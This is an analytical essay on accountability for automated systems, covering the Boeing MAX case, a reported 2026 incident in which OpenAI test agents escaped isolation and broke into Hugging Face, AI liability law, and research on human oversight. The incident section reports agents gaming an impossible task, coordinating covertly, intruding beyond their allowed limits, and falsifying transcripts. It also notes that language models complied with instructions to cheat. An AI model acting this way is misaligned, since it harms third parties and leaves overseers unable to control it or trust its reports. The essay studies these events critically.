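The crashes can look like a clear example of the problem of many hands. Leverkuhn and Teal approved a stronger MCAS, but a criminal court would need proof that they understood the danger. Forkner dealt with the FAA but hadn't designed the software. The officials who approved the manual didn't know about the redesign, and the representatives who knew about the ten-second test hadn't approved the manual. A fraud conviction requires someone who knew the truth and meant to deceive, and quite possibly nobody at Boeing knew enough about both the software and what the FAA had been told.

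This better explains why no individual went to prison than why Boeing avoided a conviction. The company had admitted the facts in 2021 and agreed to plead guilty in 2024, so its responsibility was fairly clear. Prosecutors could have continued with the charge after O'Connor rejected the plea, but they chose to settle.

Prosecutors had a serious reason for dropping the case. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made that risk credible. *US appeals court denies bid from families* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more didn't oppose it. Clement also pointed to the compensation Boeing had paid and its improved procedures. Families who wanted the case to end had a legitimate interest too, and a trial could have taken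 years.

Boeing was less likely than Forkner to be acquitted, however, because the company had promised in 2021 not to contradict the facts it admitted. Prosecutors also had less reason to trust a second set of promises after concluding that Boeing had broken the first. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, said there could be no meaningful accountability without a trial (Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). A trial would have publicly tested the claim that two technical pilots were behind the deception, and a conviction could have led to probation and an outside monitor.

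Responsibility was spread too thinly among individuals to convict most of them, but Boeing itself could still have been convicted. The spread of responsibility also helped the company indirectly, because prosecutors would have found a settlement much harder to justify if they could have proved that a senior manager knew about the danger and hid it.

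## AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code, models and data. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Unlike the crashes and overdoses described so far, the intrusion injured nobody, but there was also no driver, pilot or machine operator who might have stepped in.

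### What the agents did

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It left out the safeguards of its public products, which would have hidden the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

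METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

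Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but a published paper suggested that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating of this kind, so the attack did not help them.

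One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Other agents came across the message board and declined to take part.

### What OpenAI knew and decided

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
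| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
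| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

The leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Knowledge was similarly divided at Boeing.

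The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June are the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. They had received an alert, and stopping the test might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test, which suggests that the old ones were unclear. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

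Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what Greenblatt and METR's agreement with the company excluded, including the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says the report mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but a court can't determine from it whether OpenAI was careless.

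### Whether OpenAI was negligent

The Indian Express reports that civil claims over such breaches would most likely depend on negligence. Suppose Hugging Face sued.

Hugging Face might have trouble establishing that it was owed a duty of care. Its losses were probably staff time, new credentials and perhaps some lost business, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the two sides had a special relationship. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule against businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove people from their homes near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its servers. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, this difficulty would not arise.

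Foreseeability is easier to establish in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was testing these agents to find out how well they could hack, and by 5 July it knew that agents had taken over one of its own systems. It could therefore foresee an attack on somebody, even though nobody there could have predicted this target or these methods, just as an implant maker can foresee missed seizures without knowing which ones. This weakens the defence that AI developers are likely to raise, that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. Each publicised incident weakens it further for the next company, and Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems too.

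The dispute would then be about precautions. American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), and treat leaving out the precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring these tests would have cost $200,000, and that without it there was a 1% chance of a break-in causing $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000, so a careful company would have paid for the monitoring.

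OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, because they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply to software that only watches and raises an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This counts against OpenAI, but less than it seems to, because the company improved the monitors during its investigation, when it knew what to look for. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff had one and let the test continue.

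OpenAI's own words might matter in court. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day says they "should have", which is much closer to admitting fault. OpenAI's best defense is that it had tested the isolated environment, that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and that it made repairs before resuming. It might also ask the jury to assign some of the fault to Hugging Face, where the agents also exploited weaknesses.

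Product liability fits badly, because OpenAI hadn't sold the research model to anyone.

### Whose intent counts when a program intrudes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims who have lost at least $5,000 can sue. According to The Indian Express, law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program, rather than a human, causes the intrusion.

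OpenAI's employees intended the agents to hack, but only into the software set for the test. An early case under the CFAA shows why that limit matters. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He hadn't meant to cause damage, but the law didn't require that intent. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

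The agents' reasoning looks more incriminating. If an employee had written "arguably unauthorized" while breaking into another company, a prosecutor would read it to the jury, and the employer might also be guilty under the rule on employees' crimes that applied to Boeing. But a program isn't an employee, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The law firm thinks this hurts companies because they can't disown what their tools do.

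That is right about the act but not the intent. If a man forgets to set his handbrake and his car rolls into a shop, he is responsible for the collision, but he didn't intend it, and the car has no intent that the law could attribute to him.

A court could go further and treat the agent's reasoning as the company's, since a company that replaces its staff with agents might otherwise become harder to convict of the same conduct. But this would punish people for a state of mind that none of them had, based on text that may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

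A prosecutor might instead rely on OpenAI's decision to carry on after the warnings. The law often treats someone as intending a result if she knew it was practically certain, but on 7 July OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Restarting the tests may have been careless, even reckless, but the CFAA requires intentional access even for offences that require only reckless damage.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

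The first appeal ruling on AI agents under the CFAA concerned Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop. She relied on a 2016 ruling that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had revoked its access, even though users had shared their passwords with the company (Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*).

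On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision turned on how the assistant works:

1. The customer asks for a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots in the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
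4. The customer's browser communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The judges also worried that a broad reading of a criminal statute could make ordinary customers criminals. They limited the ruling to the facts before them and left Amazon free to pursue other claims, such as breach of contract. In September the court kept its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

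The ruling makes it easier to argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. Comet's customers had Amazon accounts and had asked it to shop for them, whereas no account holder asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and the agents ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was the one using it in July. But the ruling doesn't help to prove that OpenAI accessed the computers intentionally.

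A harder case lies between the two. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent gets into an airline's staff booking system to get a discount. Under the court's reasoning, the customer may be the one who accessed the system, but he didn't know it was happening. The agent's maker didn't intend it either, and may not have accessed anything in the legal sense. The airline would have to sue somebody for negligence or breach of contract.

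### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. One influential definition covers activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A company that breaks windows in a village by blasting rock nearby must pay for them even if it placed the charges carefully.

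In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should extend this rule to the development of some advanced AI systems. Testing agents' hacking ability with safeguards removed is a good candidate for the rule, because only a few companies do it at this level and outsiders bear much of the risk without agreeing to it. If a court applied the rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove which precaution OpenAI should have taken.

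If OpenAI argued that no reasonable care could have stopped the agents, it would support the claim that the tests were abnormally dangerous. Arguing instead that better monitoring makes such tests safe would help prove that it was negligent. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires physical harm, however, and stolen code and exposed passwords probably don't count. The rule would be more useful after an attack on a hospital or a power station.

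A court might also hesitate to impose strict liability because it could lead companies to test less, and OpenAI runs these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. But if the rule also applied after release, a company would be liable for any harm an untested model then caused.

### Who has answered so far

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, hasn't sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to, although he told CBS in August that he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. Courts rule on negligence only when someone brings a claim, so they may never decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care in July.

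Public officials have been more active. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

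Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. The computer-access law lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer or its data sue, so the nonprofit may struggle to show that it has a claim under that law over an attack on Hugging Face. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has responded by citing its published report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. These steps may help OpenAI when a court decides what to order, but they came after the attack, so they can't show that OpenAI was careful beforehand.

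OpenAI's agents also targeted systems outside Hugging Face. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about the agents' activity, and Dickinson Wright says the targets included an Australian government website containing health information. OpenAI admitted to an Australian parliamentary hearing that its response to a separate breach was "not good enough". A company can be at fault for how it treats the victims of an intrusion even if it could not have prevented the intrusion. A parliamentary hearing can make the company explain that failure in public but can't award damages.

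OpenAI has explained more than Atomic Energy of Canada did about the Therac-25, and more quickly. It also paused training and delayed its research, but it chose those consequences itself. OpenAI decided how much the outside investigators could see, whereas after the Tempe crash an agency with legal powers decided what to investigate and what to publish.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap over intent. The bill has separate rules for the companies or people who run agents and for those who develop them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

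| Party | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

Under the developer's rule, the Hugging Face case would depend only on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, because OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack. The case would no longer require proof of an intention to enter Hugging Face.

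But "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence standards, and the bill would attach criminal penalties to them. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time". Under American criminal law, people usually can't be imprisoned for an accident unless they were at least grossly negligent, and it would be harsh to imprison an engineer over a safeguard that competent colleagues also thought sufficient. The case for civil liability under these standards is much stronger.

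A different problem with the operator's rule is that recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so it makes little sense to ask whether a program was reckless. Hawley has said that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*), which correctly attributes the recklessness to the person. But an office manager who installs a popular scheduling agent will rarely know enough about it to be reckless.

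Open models make the developer's rule harder to apply. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where its developer can't monitor it. OpenAI warns that open models will soon match the hacking abilities of the ones it tested. A developer could fairly say that it can't supervise what strangers do with a downloaded model, but if it knew that the safeguards were easy to remove, a court might decide that publishing the model was unreasonable. Such a ruling could protect outsiders, but it could also end the release of capable open models that researchers and small companies use.

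President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, saying it could slow American development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). California already bars defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI.

### Insurance and logs

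Compulsory insurance is one way to make sure a liable company can pay. American nuclear law has relied on it since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and directs claims to the operator's coverage, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault.

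In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for the developers of the most advanced AI models. They would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' tests and charge careless developers more. The shared pool might have a similar effect, because each company would pay for its competitors' accidents and so would want them to be careful.

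Insurers can estimate the cost of car crashes from millions of past claims, but they have very few AI catastrophes to learn from. One flaw in a popular model could also cause thousands of losses on the same day. If liability is capped, victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap. Making only the developer liable would excuse a customer who gave an agent dangerous permissions. Regulators can't list everyone who runs a downloaded model the way they can list every nuclear reactor. Compulsory insurance therefore suits a few large developers better than it suits everyone who uses an agent.

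Another proposal would base tort rules on logs of what people told an agent to do and what it did. If the log shows that a user asked for the harmful act, the user would pay. If the agent departed from a sensible instruction, the developer would pay. If an employee overrode a warning, her employer would bear a larger share. The July logs would have been informative under these rules because they recorded both the task OpenAI had set and how far the agents strayed from it.

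The same incident shows the weakness of relying on logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, misrepresenting which commands they had run. These were small tests, and Greenblatt reports no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. But a log is poor evidence if the agent can alter it, so any such rule would need records that the agent can't reach and, as the arguments over Tesla's data suggest, a penalty for companies that lose or withhold them. A log may also show who gave an instruction without showing whether it was careless. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that agents act too fast and too often for detailed human supervision (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Many logs will therefore record only a broad goal and thousands of steps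 that nobody read.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Companies can also decide in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A reasonable argument for such a term is that the customer decides what the agent should do, which accounts it can use and whether anyone checks its work. The provider often knows none of this. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds without a limit and loses $10,000, the shop could have prevented the loss far more easily than the provider.

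The term is much less fair when the agent does something no sensible customer would expect. Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to reorder supplies, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to find a missing product code. The practice can't inspect the model or its training, and its only mistake was buying a product the provider advertised for this work. A contract that made the practice solely responsible would turn it into a moral crumple zone.

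The term binds only those who agreed to it. The supplier never did, so it can still sue the provider for negligence. But if the contract also includes an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, the provider may then try to recover the money from the dental practice. A large company can negotiate such a promise away or insure against it, but a dental practice probably can't negotiate, and it might go bankrupt before the provider recovered much.

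## Whether human approval keeps consequential actions under moral control

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face took far more steps than anyone could have approved one by one. Kellmeyer and colleagues had argued in 2016 that people must keep oversight at key decision points, or consequential actions may "become amoral". They gave the argument only a sentence, but it seems to have four steps:

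1. Moral judgment should guide any action that could seriously harm people.
2. A semi-autonomous system has no moral judgment.
3. So if nobody oversees the system when it acts, no moral judgment guides the action, and the action is amoral.
4. So a person must judge at the key decision points.

The paper gives some reason to doubt step 2, because it says that learning devices seem to meet its criteria for moral agency. But those criteria are undemanding, since they include making decisions and acting in line with beliefs but not understanding why it is bad to injure someone.

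Step 3 is weaker, because moral judgment can shape an action even when nobody exercises it at the time. Nobody approves an implanted defibrillator's shock, but engineers, regulators and a doctor weighed the risk of mistaken shocks against the risk of missed arrhythmias long beforehand. Step 4 also assumes that a person at a decision point will use moral judgment, but she may simply click "approve".

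The word "amoral" is ambiguous too, and each meaning calls for different evidence.

| What "amoral" might mean | What would show that human approval prevents it |
|---|---|
| Nobody weighed the reasons for and against the action | The approver's decision changes when the morally relevant facts change |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed for the action | The approver had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame |
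| The outcome is worse | Less harm occurs with the approver than without her |

Suppose a hospital pharmacist must approve every dose that a prescribing program calculates. She gets 400 a shift and approves them unread. The program makes fewer mistakes than the doctors did, so patients generally do better. Then it prescribes an adult's dose for a child, and the child dies. Nobody had weighed the reasons for that dose. Whether the pharmacist is to blame depends largely on whether the hospital gave her time to read the prescriptions.

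### What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without defining it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition that engineers could design for. It adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. The paper extended this theory to machines and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

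*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons people have and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. Correct results don't prove that a system tracks the right things. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

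*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and her own responsibility for it. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who is responsible because of an earlier choice, like the driver with epilepsy. With complex systems, someone other than the operator may be responsible. A pilot should check beforehand that his collision-avoidance system will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. If he did his part, they may be the ones responsible.

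A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. For example, a city might use a program to decide which caller gets the next ambulance, ranking callers by how much harm a delay would do. The program moves a man up the list when his wife says his speech has become slurred, and if the city's doctors decided to give children more priority, the rankings would change to match. It therefore meets the tracking condition. But its developers believe a doctor checks every ranking, the manager believes the dispatchers do, and the dispatchers believe they must follow the list. The program fails the tracing condition because everyone misunderstands their own role.

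The reverse could also happen. A doctor might understand the program thoroughly and accept responsibility for its rankings, while the program gives low priority to callers who speak little English because it misses their symptoms. The city would then know whom to hold responsible, but the program would not track those callers' needs.

The tracking and tracing conditions don't require anyone to approve individual actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that having a human in the loop isn't enough for control, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. It isn't always necessary either, because the system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Tracking addresses the worry that nobody weighed the reasons, and tracing addresses the worry that nobody can be blamed. A system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals.

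The definition doesn't specify whose reasons a system must respond to, and the answer can determine whether the system meets it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. In the Benavides crash, the car tracked McGee's wish to go faster when he pressed the accelerator, but not the safety of the couple beside the road.

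### Professionals who accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice images but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

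| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. Based on the figures in the table, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists therefore did worse than they would have by accepting every suggestion. But the experimenters chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how radiologists would perform with a real product.

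This evidence mainly concerns outcomes, but it also suggests that many radiologists gave the image less weight than they thought. It is little help in deciding who is to blame. A radiologist who misses an obvious tumour may be careless, but the low scores of all three groups suggest that a hospital should expect such mistakes.

People can also trust a system too little. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research on both too much trust and too little. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Simply encouraging people to disagree with the machine more often could therefore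 make decisions less fair.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected their choices.

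The finding is evidence against the claim that oversight improves outcomes, at least for this kind of harm. It also shows why weighing reasons isn't enough. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so they had considered reasons, but not the ones that would have protected the applicants. Better software would have helped those applicants more than another reviewer with the same priorities.

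### People who delegate dishonesty

An overseer may also want the system to do something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more by reporting a higher number. Some reported the result themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

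- They wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll.
- They chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from.
- They set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

About 95% of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal. Choosing examples also led to more cheating than writing rules did. Cheating increased whether participants had chosen to delegate or had no choice.

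These participants controlled the key decision, yet their involvement made the outcome worse, probably because a vague goal let them profit from a lie without asking for one. This leaves no responsibility gap, because a person who sets the scale toward profit can easily foresee what the machine will do. But the results do show that a person's making the decision is poor evidence that she weighed it honestly.

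Another finding by Köbis and colleagues supports the 2016 argument: large language models were far more likely than human agents to comply when participants gave written instructions to cheat outright. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A company therefore loses a safeguard when it replaces a clerk who refuses to falsify a report with a program that would comply. The most useful person to keep in the loop may therefore be someone who doesn't profit from the action. The sums at stake were small, so people might behave differently where a lie could injure someone.

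### How often users approve agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands that could do damage. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Users who approve requests without reading them would produce a high approval rate, but so would careful users if nearly every request were harmless. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.8%. To know whether approval prevents harm, Anthropic would have to measure what share of dangerous requests users refuse.

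Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a more sensible use of attention, though the figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

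Companies are reducing how often agents ask people for permission. In 2025 Anthropic said that restricting which files and websites the agent could reach had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Its auto mode lets a second AI model decide whether an action is safe, so people review fewer actions. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, that model missed 17%. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for people, so the test doesn't show whether the change makes outcomes better or worse.

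### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that little evidence supported them and that they did harm, because promising oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and lets the officials who bought it blame the employees who operate it.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this reasoning contradicts the purpose of using COMPAS, which can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

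Green gives an example of shifted blame in which Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed. Yet according to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved criticism for relying on the match, but they were also partly a moral crumple zone, because their superiors had chosen a tool that was nearly always wrong.

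Green wants to replace the general requirement for human oversight with a decision made before the system is in use. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and give evidence that any planned oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. This moves the key decision from the individual case to the purchase, where officials have time to think and can fairly be held responsible. This process would be slow, however, and reviewers can't easily foresee how a system will behave after its maker updates it.

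Some of Green's conclusions go further than his evidence. He writes that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, but he also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Those staff could draw on what callers had told them about the family, which the algorithm's score didn't fully reflect. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the same image the AI had supposedly read. People may be much better at oversight when they know something the system doesn't.

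### Fewer and better decision points

The evidence weighs most heavily against requiring one person to approve everything. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day and she spends ten seconds on each request, or about 33 minutes a day. If it asked only about the five most serious actions, she could spend more than six minutes on each in the same total time, enough to read an email before it was sent or ask a colleague about a payment.

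Somebody must first decide which actions are serious enough to need human approval. Kellmeyer and colleagues didn't say what makes a decision point "key", and they acknowledged that criteria for when a person should override a device had yet to be developed. Irreversible actions are good candidates for approval, as are those that affect people who never agreed to the system's use. The person deciding must also have enough time to think. The MAX pilots, who Boeing assumed would respond within seconds, had no time to deliberate.

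An overseer needs information and authority as much as time. She needs evidence that is independent of the system's recommendation, and she must be able to refuse without being punished for the delay. Requiring her to reach a preliminary decision before she sees the recommendation can also help. Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to do this.

Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to stop AI errors from affecting human decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training to use AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73%, compared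 with 85% for the doctors given error-free advice. The trial was small and had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

Employers can test how well their overseers perform. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice. A company could similarly test the users who approve an agent's requests by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones, provided that approving them had no real effect. It would learn how often users catch a harmful request and how often they refuse a harmless one.

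Test results would also make blame fairer. If overseers catch 95% of planted errors under normal working conditions, one who misses an obvious error has little excuse. If they catch only 30%, the employer knows that its safeguard doesn't work and bears most of the blame if it keeps relying on it. Uber already had some of this knowledge in Tempe, because it had recordings of its drivers breaking the phone rule.

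Better oversight doesn't fully answer Green's objection, because he argues that some systems would be unjust even with perfect overseers, such as accurate facial recognition that the police use mainly against one group. That is a reason to reject such a system rather than let it run unsupervised. The objection is much weaker against a heart implant or a braking system, whose purpose hardly anyone disputes.

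### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. They must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
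- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Providers of such systems must make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

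These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Cars and aircraft remain largely outside Article 14 because the Act leaves them to their own safety legislation.

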